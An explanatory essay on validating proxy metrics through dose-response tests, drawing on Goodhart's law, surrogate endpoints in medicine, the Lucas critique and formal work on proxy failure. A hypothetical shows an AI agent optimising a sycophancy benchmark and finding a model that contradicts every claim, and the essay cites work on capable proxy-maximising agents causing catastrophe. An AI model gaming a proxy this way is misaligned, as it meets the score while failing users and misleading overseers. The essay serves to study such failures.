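# Validating a proxy objective in one family of interventions and across the space an optimiser will explore

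## What does it mean to validate a proxy for optimisation?

A proxy objective is a measurable score used in place of an outcome that is slow, costly or hard to measure. Schools use test scores as a stand-in for education, and drug trials often use a laboratory value as a stand-in for survival. Developers of AI models rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, because they cannot read every conversation a model will have. Before trusting such a score, a careful user will usually change the system in one particular way, a little at first and then more, to see whether the score and the outcome improve together. If they do, the user may be tempted to run a search for whatever changes raise the score most. The search may change the system in ways that nobody tried during the check, and the check may then be worth much less than it seemed. Economists, medical researchers and machine-learning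 researchers have all run into versions of this problem.

### Terms and notation

The *target* is the outcome someone wants, and the *proxy* is the measurable score they use in its place. An *intervention* is any deliberate change to a system, such as giving a patient a drug, changing a model's training data or adding an instruction to its prompt. An *intervention family* is a set of interventions of one kind that differ mainly in strength, which is called the *dose*. Ten, twenty and forty milligrams of the same drug belong to one family, while surgery for the illness that the drug treats is outside it.

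An *optimiser* is any process that searches for interventions or outputs with a high proxy score. Examples include gradient training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps, a person who draws a hundred samples and keeps the one with the highest score, and an AI agent that designs and runs its own experiments. The *explored space* is everything a given optimiser can reach and might select.

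Let x be an intervention, V(x) the value of the target after it, and P(x) the value of the proxy. A family is a path x(t), where t is the dose and x(0) leaves the system unchanged. Dose-response validation means showing that P(x(t)) and V(x(t)) both change steadily, and together, as t rises. The optimiser searches for a high P(x) anywhere in the space X that it explores. In most cases of interest, the tested path covers only a small part of X.

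P can differ from V without being a bad proxy. If P = aV + b with a positive a, P is just V in other units. Both rank all interventions in the same order, so an optimiser can use either. Most proxies differ from the target by more than that. Some leave out part of what matters, as a step count leaves out most of health. Others include everything relevant but combine it crudely, for instance by adding two quantities whose proper weights nobody knows. Still others measure something else that tends to go along with the target. Neth draws these distinctions in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a simplified measure does harm, and grants that proxies have the advantage of allowing decisions where the true value is too complicated to measure.

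Neth uses the term "proxy failure" for cases in which the true value eventually goes down as the proxy goes up. Whether the true value has gone down depends on what the result is compared with. In Neth's toy example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, limited resources force a trade-off between them, and the best attainable mix is about 3.32 of each, or 6.64 in total. An optimiser that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Starting from 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but starting from 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, though this is still far below the best attainable total.

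### A hypothetical example

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop endorsing users' false beliefs. This example and all its numbers are invented.

The target is expert review of real conversations, which takes weeks. Reviewers mark whether the model handled each of the user's factual claims properly, by accepting it if true or correcting it if false. The proxy is a benchmark that takes minutes. In every test conversation, a simulated user makes a false claim, and the score is the percentage of replies that correct it.

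To validate the benchmark, the developer trains five versions of the model, with corrective examples added to the training data at doses of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. Each example is a conversation in which an assistant politely corrects a mistaken user. Suppose also that one in five of the claims in real conversations is false, and that the model still accepts 95 per cent of true claims at every dose. If the model corrects false claims as often in real conversations as on the benchmark, the review score is V = 0.2P + 0.8A, where A is the percentage of true claims it accepts.

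| Corrective examples added | Benchmark score, P | Expert review, V |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 84 |
| 5% | 50 | 86 |
| 10% | 60 | 88 |
| 20% | 70 | 90 |
| 40% | 80 | 92 |

This is about as clean as a dose-response result can be. Expert review scores rise by two points for every ten points on the benchmark, and a straight line through the results predicts that a model with a perfect benchmark score would get 96 from the reviewers.

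The developer now gives the benchmark to an AI agent and tells it to raise the score by any change of data, loss (the quantity that training minimises) or prompt. The agent could find a model that contradicts every claim. This model corrects every false claim, so P is 100, but it also disputes every true one, so A is 0 and V is 20. The developer's measurements were accurate, but A never changed in the tested family, so they could not show what happens when it does. The agent could also find a training method that improves both scores. The developer cannot tell from the table which it will find.

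Ordinary benchmarks can lose validity in less dramatic ways. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists training on public data that happens to include the test items, selective reporting, and tuning a model to its raters' preferences. The more developers do these things, the more the score measures their optimisation rather than the capability the benchmark was meant to detect.

### Three uses of a proxy

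How much evidence a proxy needs depends on how people will use it. Monitoring one system requires the least. If the developer runs the benchmark every week on a model already in service, the benchmark score only has to change when the quality of real conversations changes, under the kinds of drift the model normally undergoes. Past weeks in which both were measured are reasonable evidence for that, as long as nobody starts adjusting the model to improve the weekly score.

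Comparing a few given options requires more of a proxy than tracking one system over time, because the options may differ from each other in ways that a single system does not change. The order now matters, so whenever P ranks one option above another, V should too. Online businesses depend on this when they show different versions of a product to different users and pick a winner on a fast metric, long before they could observe the slow outcome they care about. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for scoring how reliable such metrics are, looks for user segments where the proxy gives the wrong signal, because a metric can agree well with the outcome in aggregate and still mislead about particular groups. The number of comparisons is still limited, since four candidate models give only six pairs to get right. If the decision is important enough, the developer can commission four expert reviews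 to settle the ranking.

An optimiser generates its own options instead of choosing from a fixed list, and keeps the ones with the highest scores. A single x with a high P and a low V can therefore spoil the result if the optimiser reaches it, even when the two measures are related on average. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a long analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state formally that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference distribution does not imply that the option with the best proxy value also has the best target value.

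They also give a condition that would be enough. Put P and V on a common scale and suppose that they never differ by more than some amount ε anywhere in X. Let x_P be the option with the highest proxy value and x_V the one with the highest target value. Then

V(x_V) ≤ P(x_V) + ε ≤ P(x_P) + ε ≤ V(x_P) + 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the error bound, and the middle step holds because x_P has the highest proxy value. The optimiser therefore loses at most 2ε of the target value by choosing on the proxy.

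This argument requires the error bound ε to hold everywhere in X. In the hypothetical example, the developer can predict a review score from a benchmark score P with the formula 76 + 0.2P. The prediction is exact for all five tested models, so ε is 0 across them. Once X includes the model that contradicts everyone, for which the prediction is 96 and the truth is 20, ε is at least 76 points and the guarantee rules nothing out. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the argument only needs the proxy not to underrate the best option, x_V, by more than ε, and not to overrate the option that the optimiser picks, x_P, by more than ε. But either option may lie outside the tested family, where the developer has measured nothing.

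The same proxy can be adequate for one optimiser and dangerous for another. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result of this kind. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. But for any positive amount of information, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present state of affairs. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The theorem is about idealised agents, but the practical point also applies to the benchmark. A researcher who tries ten mixtures of training data explores a small space. An agent with a lot of compute and permission to rewrite the loss explores a much bigger one, so evidence that was good enough for the researcher may not be enough for the agent.

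### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023, *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*).

The law came out of an episode at the Bank of England that Goodhart (1997) recounts in *Whither Now?* from his time as an adviser there. Britain's main clearing banks had been under direct credit controls more or less continuously since 1939. Around 1970 Goodhart and his colleagues estimated the demand for money, which is how much money the public holds at given incomes and interest rates, and found a fairly stable relationship. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting the controls, reasoning that if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, interest rates should be enough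 to maintain monetary stability. The authorities adopted the new approach in 1971. The estimated relationship broke down in 1972 and 1973, when broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for.

Goodhart thinks much of the collapse is explained by the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive interest rates, though critics blamed lax monetary policy. At the extreme, some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. If he is right, the episode closely resembles the benchmark example, because the economists had estimated their relationship on data from a period of controls, and the Bank then relied on it for a policy that removed the controls and so changed how banks behaved. The relationship for narrow money,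 known as M1, stayed stable through the same years. Goodhart adds that in most developed countries the relationship that broke down most clearly was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure.

Goodhart put the observation in what he calls a jocular footnote, in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The shorter version that most people know is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024) credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’* is about the auditing of British universities. The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea at least as early, and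 presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. The 1976 paper warns that the more heavily people use social indicators for decisions, the more those indicators become corrupted and distort the processes they monitor.

People have restated Goodhart's law so often that it may no longer be clear what the term means, as Manheim and Garrabrant remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Their paper separates four types of failure. Other work studies formally why proxy and target diverge. For example, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses what happens when a proxy's errors are occasionally enormous.

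The short version of Goodhart's law is little help to a developer with a table of clean results, because it is a reason to doubt every score, including those that would have held up. Sienicki and Sienicki are more specific, and write that a proxy "needs validation under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide". A developer can look up which interventions the validation covered and which ones the optimiser is able to try.

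Sometimes the second list is available. Hennessy and Goodhart study a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated historical data and then publishes it, as a lender might publish a credit score. Future applicants alter their inputs to get a better prediction, and in the simplest case each alteration costs them c/2 times its square. An applicant then shifts an input with coefficient β by β/c, which raises the prediction by β²/c, and the total bias is the sum of these terms over all inputs. The statistician can subtract this total from the formula in advance, and the predictions are then as good as they were on the unmanipulated data. This works because the statistician knows what each alteration costs and can calculate what every applicant will do. A developer who lets an agent change the data, the loss and the prompt has no comparable information from which to calculate what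 the agent will do.

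## What does a dose-response result in one family show?

The best-known use of graded evidence in medical reasoning comes from the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill. *The environment and disease* (Hill, 1965) lists nine things to consider before concluding that an exposure causes an illness rather than merely occurring alongside it. The fifth is the "biological gradient", meaning that more exposure should tend to produce more of the effect. Hill did not intend the nine as rigid criteria, and a gradient alone does not prove causation, but it is less likely than a single difference to arise by accident.

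If an intervention does nothing and the measurements vary only by chance, a single before-and-after comparison will still show an improvement about half the time. The results from five doses can fall in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders, so they will fall in exactly the predicted order by chance about once in 120 attempts, or once in 5,040 with seven doses.

A gradient also rules out some confounders, which are other causes that accompany the intervention. In the hypothetical benchmark example, the developer might have retrained the four treated models with newer software than the original. That could explain why they all beat the original, but it would help the model with 5 per cent corrective examples as much as the one with 40 per cent. A confounder has to grow with the dose to produce a gradient, and some do. Heavy smokers may also drink more than light smokers, and the 40 per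 cent model may have trained for longer than the others because it had more data. The developer could check this by training a second set of models with the same amounts of unrelated conversation added. If their scores rose just as much, the corrections would not be the cause of the improvement.

### Graded response in model activations

Some researchers steer an AI model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They multiply the list by a strength, which serves as the dose. *Criterion E2 — Graded Response*, one of a series of standards for judging such interventions, requires measuring performance on the task at seven or more strengths. The effect should be negligible below some threshold, grow steadily above it and then level off. Researchers should also report, at every strength, scores on things the intervention is not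 supposed to change.

A plateau helps distinguish an intervention on a specific mechanism, which should stop having more effect once the mechanism is saturated, from one that damages the model and will keep making everything worse. A companion standard, *Criterion E1 — Intervention Reach*, adds that researchers should measure the activations before and after the intervention, because code can run without errors and still change the wrong component or barely change the right one. In either case, a flat response would be no evidence about the proxy.

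A plateau is weaker evidence than this reasoning suggests, because a score can also level off when it nears the limit of its scale. No benchmark score can exceed 100 per cent, and a model that already produces gibberish cannot do much worse. The off-task comparison seems more valuable. For the developer in the example, an obvious off-task measure is how often the model accepts true claims, which the benchmark leaves out. The developer's table would not meet the standard anyway, since it has only five doses and no plateau.

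### Graded damage to workflows

Researchers also test metrics with graded interventions, damaging an output by increasing amounts and checking whether its score falls. In *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this for workflows, which are sets of written steps with a record of which steps must precede others. Their work grew out of more than two years of running a system that turns troubleshooting guides into workflows. Changing the underlying model or its prompt often produced a workflow that differed from the approved one, and engineers had to decide whether the difference mattered. A fall in a metric from 0.90 to 0.84 might reflect harmless rewording or the loss of an essential dependency.

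The researchers took 4,973 reference workflows and had language models alter each one by deleting, merging or rewording steps. They applied each type of change to 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the steps, which gave 44,757 altered versions. Automatic checks compared the number of changes with the number requested. The researchers also inspected 90 versions by hand, and 89 passed. They then scored the versions with seven metrics.

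Five of the metrics show the range of results. Graph F1 measures how much of the reference structure survives, BLEU counts overlapping word sequences, and BERTScore compares the meaning of steps using a language model's internal representations. Kendall's τ compares the order of steps. The fifth metric is a score given by GPT-4o, a language model, using a marking scheme. The table gives average scores at 10, 30 and 50 per cent, in that order.

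| Metric | Steps deleted | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 | 0.90, 0.76, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.66, 0.45 | 0.97, 0.91, 0.85 |
| BLEU | 0.79, 0.52, 0.29 | 0.87, 0.71, 0.51 | 0.85, 0.66, 0.50 |
| BERTScore | 0.81, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.41, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.79 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.81, 0.61, 0.44 | 0.74, 0.46, 0.17 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.64, 0.36, 0.32 | 0.65, 0.41, 0.37 | 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 |

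Kendall's τ falls sharply when workflow steps are merged but barely changes when they are reworded, because rewording doesn't change their order. Someone who tested it only on reworded workflows would have thought it insensitive.

Workflows with half their steps deleted have a higher average BERTScore than those with 30 per cent deleted. Kanda and colleagues trace this to the way they apply the metric, which compares only as many opening steps as the shorter workflow contains. Heavier deletion reduces the average number of steps compared from 5.5 to 3.0, and deletion displaces the earliest steps least. Testing only at 10 and 50 per cent would have missed the anomaly, because the score falls from 0.81 to 0.72 between those levels.

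The same problem affects one of their summary statistics. They define a metric's sensitivity as the average of its two slopes, where s₁₀, s₃₀ and s₅₀ are its mean scores at the three severities:

½ [(s₁₀ − s₃₀)/0.2 + (s₃₀ − s₅₀)/0.2] = 2.5 (s₁₀ − s₅₀).

The middle score cancels out, so the statistic cannot distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop or a dip. Kanda and colleagues therefore also report the two slopes separately. For the GPT-4o judge under deletion, the slopes are 1.38 and then 0.21, so the judge separates light from moderate damage but barely separates moderate from severe.

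Even when averages lie on a nearly straight line, they can be a poor guide to individual cases. To detect missing steps, the researchers suggest an alert whenever Graph F1 or a closely related metric falls below 0.75, which is about the average at 30 per cent deletion. This alert misses 41.6 per cent of the workflows with that much deleted.

### Graded pressure on teams of agents

Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, apply pressure to AI agents while they work, instead of damaging a finished output. Their benchmark has 900 tasks in which several agents pass messages to each other, and four metrics for failures that occur along the way. To test the metrics, they applied each kind of pressure at low, medium and high levels to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 50 tasks at each level. The last column gives the rank correlation between pressure level and score,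 which runs from −1 to 1.

| What increases | What the metric measures | Low | Medium | High | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | Turns in which an agent breaks a rule | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.139 | 0.211 |
| Plausibility of a planted falsehood | Responses that treat it as true | 0.401 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.411 |
| Intensity of leakage injection | Private identifiers that appear in a later task | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.261 | 0.146 |
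| Separation between agents | How far a marked string travels through the team | 0.727 | 0.605 | 0.360 | −0.313 |

All four metrics move in the expected direction. Mazumder and colleagues put the probability of that happening by chance at 1 in 16, so this is fairly weak evidence. The graded design gives stronger evidence because the three averages are in the right order for every metric. If the levels made no difference, each set of three would have a 1 in 6 chance of being in that order, and all four sets together would have a 1 in 1,296 chance.

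But the correlations are fairly weak, so the level is a poor guide to the score on any particular task. For leakage, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero (−0.023 to 0.308). Mazumder and colleagues also state that each kind of pressure leaves the other three metrics stable, which would be good evidence that the metrics are specific. However, their tabulated perturbation results show each metric only under its own kind of pressure.

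### Measuring the proxy alone or measuring both

Neither of these benchmarks is a full dose-response validation, because each measures only the proxy P(x(t)) as the dose t rises. The final outcome V(x(t)) is assumed to change as expected. Tests that blur an image by increasing amounts to see whether a quality metric falls can have the same design.

Kanda and colleagues assigned the target values rather than running any of the workflows, because no shared test environment could execute them all. A workflow with 30 per cent of its steps deleted or merged gets 0.7, while rewording leaves the value unchanged at every severity. Lowering the value is reasonable for deleted steps but more debatable for merged ones. The researchers count merging as damage because each step is supposed to correspond to one tool, but a workflow with merged steps might still do its job.

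The interpretation can depend entirely on these assumed values. BLEU falls from 0.85 to 0.66 to 0.50 as more steps are reworded. This curve is as smooth as any in the table, but it counts against BLEU because rewording is supposed to be harmless. If the researchers had treated rewording as damage, the same scores would have counted in BLEU's favour. BLEU also gives almost the same average score to workflows with half their steps reworded (0.50) and those with half their steps merged (0.51), although their assigned values are 1 and 0.5 respectively.

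In *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) make small changes to translations, speech transcripts and rankings, such as dropping a word or swapping two items. They explicitly assume that the changed version is worse "with high probability", and count how often a metric gives the original the better score. This avoids the cost of human annotation, which the main machine-translation conference has used to validate metrics since 2008. The assumption is reasonable for good translations, because deleting a random word rarely improves them.

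The assumption that removing a word makes a translation worse is less secure when the translation is already bad. Deviyani and Diaz find that translation metrics score the original above the altered version less often when the original is poor, and conclude that the metrics do not distinguish well between very low levels of quality. That may be right, but removing a word from a garbled translation may also do no harm, leaving no drop in quality for the metric to detect. Human ratings of the altered translations would help to separate the two explanations.

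Two of Mazumder and colleagues' four metrics use a language model to label the agents' responses. A human annotator agreed with one such judge, GPT 4.1 mini, on 86.7 per cent of 270 labels, but the main reported scores come from a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Even perfect labels would show only that an agent broke a rule or believed a falsehood, and Mazumder and colleagues leave the relation between their metrics and final task success to future work.

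Measuring both the proxy and the target means paying to measure the target at every dose, as the hypothetical developer did by commissioning expert reviews of all five models. But a developer can't otherwise find a dose at which the proxy keeps rising and the target does not.

### What a clean curve supports

If the developer's results hold up, they show that the benchmark is sensitive enough to detect the effect of corrective examples. They also show that when corrective examples at doses from 0 to 40 per cent raise the score, the conversations improve too. A proxy-only test would have supported the first conclusion, but the second would have rested on an assumption about the target. A developer who only wants to choose a dose within that range may need no further validation of the benchmark.

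Extending the line much further is not safe. Suppose that at 80 per cent the model corrects 90 per cent of false claims but disputes claims so readily that it accepts only 80 per cent of true ones. The line predicts a review score of 94. The actual score would be 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 80 = 82, lower than the 84 the model had with no corrective examples.

A dose-response result in one family also leaves combinations of interventions untested. Corrective examples and a prompt that tells the model to check every claim might each be harmless alone but together produce the same argumentative model. Kanda and colleagues applied their three kinds of damage separately, and they warn that their calibration may not extend to kinds they left out, such as added steps, changed order or the wrong choice of tool. We also can't estimate from one family how much the relation between proxy and target varies across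 families.

Some very bad proxies would also have passed the developer's test. Models trained on polite corrections probably use the word "actually" more often as the dose rises. If so, a count of that word would rise steadily with the review score. An optimiser used to raise the count could add an instruction to begin every sentence with "actually", which would not help the model tell true claims from false ones.

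## Why can a proxy track the target in one family and fail in another?

A count of the word "actually" would pass the developer's test if polite corrections changed the model's judgement and its vocabulary in a fixed ratio. Other interventions can change that ratio. Even a proxy that measures part of the target can fail this way, as a model with only two ingredients can show.

### Substance and appearance

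Suppose a developer wants an AI model to write more useful answers, and an intervention can change only two things about them. It can add substance, s, meaning better content, and it can add appearance, p, meaning a more confident and polished tone. Readers benefit from substance, but confidence that the content doesn't justify misleads them. A quick automatic grader rewards both and gives appearance twice the weight:

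V = s − p

P = s + 2p

Each intervention is then an arrow in the plane from (0, 0) to (s, p). Its direction represents the intervention family, and its length, √(s² + p²), represents the dose. We set the largest possible dose to 1.

The developer tests the family with direction (1, 0.1), which adds ten parts of substance for every part of appearance. At full dose, the proxy P is about 1.19 and the target V is about 0.90, and at half the dose both are half as large. P and V correlate perfectly in this family, and V rises by 0.75 points for each one-point rise in P.

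When P and V are both weighted sums, they change in proportion along any straight line from the starting point, so the correlation would have been perfect in every family that raised them both. The developer has learned only the ratio between their changes in one direction.

An optimiser can choose the direction as well as the dose. It can raise P fastest by adding the ingredients in proportion to their weights in P, which is the direction (1, 2). At full length, P is then about 2.24, almost twice what the tested family reached. V is about −0.45, whereas the developer's ratio would have predicted 1.68.

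| Direction (s, p) | P at full length | V at full length | Change in V per point of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.1) | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Stopping early would not help here, because V falls from the first step in direction (1, 2). Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises the true value in some neighbourhood of the starting state. The grader's score isn't locally valid, although it passed a clean test at every dose from 0 to 1. Only about 40 per cent of the directions that raise P also raise V, counting interventions that remove substance or appearance as well as those that add them.

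Testing more doses in the same direction would not reveal the problem, but testing almost any other direction would. V has two unknown weights and each family gives one equation, so two families are enough to find both weights. With a thousand ingredients, the developer would need a thousand independent families, and real interventions rarely combine by simple addition.

### Variation between families

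The last column of the table gives each family's slope, the change in the target per unit change in the proxy. A developer who doesn't know the ingredients can treat these slopes as draws from a distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. If τ is small, the slope in one family is a good guide to the slopes in the others.

Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues use a model of this kind for surrogate endpoints, the medical name for proxies, in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019). They developed it for diseases such as advanced colorectal cancer, where the relation between surrogate and survival may differ between classes of treatment. In the model, each class has its own straight line relating a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on the final outcome, and the slopes come from a common normal distribution.

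Researchers have judged surrogates within a class of treatments by three criteria from earlier work by Daniels and Hughes. The criteria concern the line relating treatments' effects on the surrogate to their effects on the outcome. Its slope should differ from zero, it should pass through the origin (so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has none on the outcome), and the studies should lie exactly on it. A surrogate could meet all three criteria in one class and still have a very different slope in another.

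Suppose the developer measures a slope of 1.0 in one family, with a standard error of 0.05, and has no prior idea of the average slope β (statisticians call this a flat prior). The slope of a new family can differ from 1.0 for three reasons. The measurement may be slightly off, the tested family may lie above or below the average, and the new family may do so too. These errors are independent, so their variances add up to

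0.05² + τ² + τ² = 0.0025 + 2τ².

If τ is 0.8, the standard deviation of the prediction is about 1.13, so zero is 0.88 standard deviations below 1.0. Under a normal distribution, there is then a 19 per cent chance that the new slope is negative, which would mean that raising the proxy lowers the target. If τ is 0.2, zero is almost 3.5 standard deviations below 1.0, and the chance is about 0.02 per cent.

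| τ | One family, standard error 0.05 | One family, unlimited doses | Average slope known to be 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 18.9% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

Testing unlimited doses would remove only the 0.0025, so it would make almost no difference. Testing many families would help more because it would give a precise estimate of the average slope, but if τ is 0.8, roughly one new family in ten would still have a negative slope.

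The developer cannot estimate τ from a single family, however many doses it includes. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they have measured both surrogate and outcome in one completed study but only the surrogate in a new one. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) considers how the relationship between surrogate and outcome in the new study might deviate from that in the old one. But researchers have to specify the size of the deviations themselves, and Hsiao and Parast (2026) point out in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that they typically don't know it.

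Hsiao and Parast therefore use several completed studies. They fit an average curve relating outcome to surrogate, separately for treated and untreated patients, and estimate how far individual studies deviate from it. They then simulate many possible sets of outcomes for the new study and count how often the treatment does harm. They call the result the "resilience probability", although a higher value means harm is more likely. The method can only account for differences that the completed studies contain. Ten trials of one drug would show how the relationship varies between hospitals and groups of patients, but very little about how it would change with another drug.

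A few families give only a rough estimate of τ. If a developer measures slopes precisely in three families and finds that the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95 per cent confidence interval for τ runs from about 0.10 to 1.26, which covers every row of the table. With ten families and the same standard deviation, it runs from 0.14 to 0.37.

Some families may also be too different from the others to belong to the same distribution. For these cases, Papanikos and colleagues offer a second version of their model, which estimates an unusual family's slope mostly from that family's own data. A slope can't be estimated this way for a family that nobody has tried yet, because it has no data of its own.

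### Causal routes

The slopes differ because interventions can affect the proxy and the target through different mechanisms. In the benchmark example, corrective training examples improve the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones, which raises both the benchmark score (the proxy) and the quality of real conversations (the target). If the test questions leak into the training data, the score can rise without any improvement in that ability or in real conversations. Making the model quicker to dispute true claims harms real conversations but leaves the score unchanged, because every user in the benchmark makes a false claim.

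Suppose an intervention improves the shared cause enough to raise proxy and target by one unit each. It also adds a units to the proxy by a separate route and b units to the target by another. The slope for its family is then

(1 + b) / (1 + a).

If a higher dose increases all these effects in proportion, the dose cancels out, and the relationship between proxy and target looks equally clean whatever a and b are. In the tested family of the two-ingredient model, appearance adds 0.2 to the proxy and takes 0.1 from the target for each unit of substance, so the slope is (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.2) = 0.75, as found earlier. In direction (1, 2), appearance adds 4 and takes away 2, so the slope is (1 − 2)/(1 + 4) = −1/5. A large a makes the proxy exaggerate the benefit. But while the proxy is rising, the target falls only if b is below −1, because only then does the separate harm outweigh the shared gain.

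### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, which medical statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is strongly and positively correlated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. Some drugs for irregular heartbeat are the best-known example. VanderWeele's *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013) shows that the paradox requires at least one of three things: an opposing direct effect, confounding, or what he calls a lack of transitivity. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

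An intervention has an opposing direct effect when it also harms the target by a route that bypasses the proxy. A drug might lower blood pressure enough to prevent 10 deaths per thousand patients but cause 15 by damaging the liver. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on why markers that predict cancer survival can fail as surrogates, distinguishes two cases. If the toxicity is independent of the surrogate, larger improvements in the surrogate can still go with better survival, but if it grows in proportion to the benefit, those improvements may bring no gain in survival.

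The first version can mislead someone who compares only treated patients. Suppose a drug causes 12 deaths per thousand patients at any dose, while low, medium and high doses prevent 4, 8 and 10. Deaths fall as the dose rises, yet every dose is worse than no drug. A dose-response test should therefore include a dose of zero, as the developer's did.

Confounding arises if something else drives both the proxy and the target. For example, better AI models might write longer answers, and across the models on sale, each extra hundred words might go with 5 more points from expert reviewers. But length itself might bore the reviewers and lower the score by 2 points per hundred words. A developer who relied on the correlation and told a model to write 200 more words would expect to gain 10 points but would lose 4.

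A lack of transitivity means that the people whose surrogate improves under treatment are not the people whom a better surrogate would help. Suppose patients survive if the level of a blood marker is at least 1 and die otherwise, and 100 patients all start at 1. A drug raises the level to 3 in 60 of them, who would have survived anyway, and lowers it to 0 in the other 40. The average level rises from 1 to 1.8, but the number of survivors falls from 100 to 60. The drug has no direct effect on survival and nothing confounds the relationship, but the average hides who gained and who lost. An average benchmark score could similarly hide gains in some kinds of conversation and losses in others.

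Statisticians have tried to state in advance when a surrogate is safe. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the formal work back to Prentice's 1989 criteria. The central criterion requires the surrogate to capture all of the treatment's effect on the outcome, so that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. Meeting this criterion rules out a separate route to the outcome only for the treatments being compared, since the next drug may have side effects of its own.

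Some later criteria, such as those in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), are easier to test because they involve only observed data. Hsiao and Parast object to relying on such tests, including their own. In a completed study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, researchers can already see whether the treatment helped, so whether the conditions hold there is "arguably, irrelevant". They need to know whether the paradox will occur in the new study. The objection seems right whenever the new intervention is of a different kind, although a condition that holds in many varied studies would still be some evidence about the next one.

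### The Lucas critique

Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. He argued that the relationships economists estimate from past data depend on how people make decisions, and that people decide differently when policy changes. An estimated relationship can therefore break down when a government bases a new policy on it.

The standard example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. When prices rise faster than people expected, firms may take on more workers for a while, partly because wages lag behind. Suppose that

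unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with all figures in per cent. Over a long period people expect inflation of 2 per cent. In years when it turns out to be 2, 3 or 4 per cent, unemployment is 5, 4.5 or 4 per cent. An economist who plots these years will see a perfect dose-response curve and may tell the government that permanent inflation of 6 per cent would reduce unemployment to 3 per cent. Once people expect 6 per cent, though, unemployment returns to 5 per cent and the country is left with the inflation.

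The economist had data on one family of interventions, unexpected inflation at various levels. A permanent policy belongs to another family because it also changes expectations. The breakdown in Britain's demand for money after 1971 may be another such case.

Lucas's argument depends on people noticing a policy and responding to it. Proxies can fail without any such response, as in the two-ingredient model, where nobody anticipates anything. His remedy still applies more widely. He wanted economists to estimate what a policy change leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use these to predict how people would behave under the new policy.

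### Neth's conditions for harm

In the cases so far, the optimiser did harm because it happened to find a bad direction. Neth asks when maximising a proxy must eventually do harm, using a model that the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, the state of the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a minimum level. The true value depends on all of them, while the proxy rises with some and ignores the rest. Every feature uses up limited resources, so past some point more of one means less of another.

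In this model, any state that maximises the proxy has every ignored feature at its lowest possible value. If an ignored feature were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it without affecting the proxy and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy does count. The proxy would then rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

The ignored features might matter so little that minimising them does no real harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called Compactness, which roughly means that pushing any feature up or down without limit eventually either drives the true value below any given level or exhausts the resources. Under this condition, the true value can fall arbitrarily low if the minimum of some ignored feature is low enough.

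Neth argues that this condition is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low enough. In the happiness and beauty example, someone who starts with 2 of each avoids a loss only because beauty cannot fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes any true value with a limit on how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail there too.

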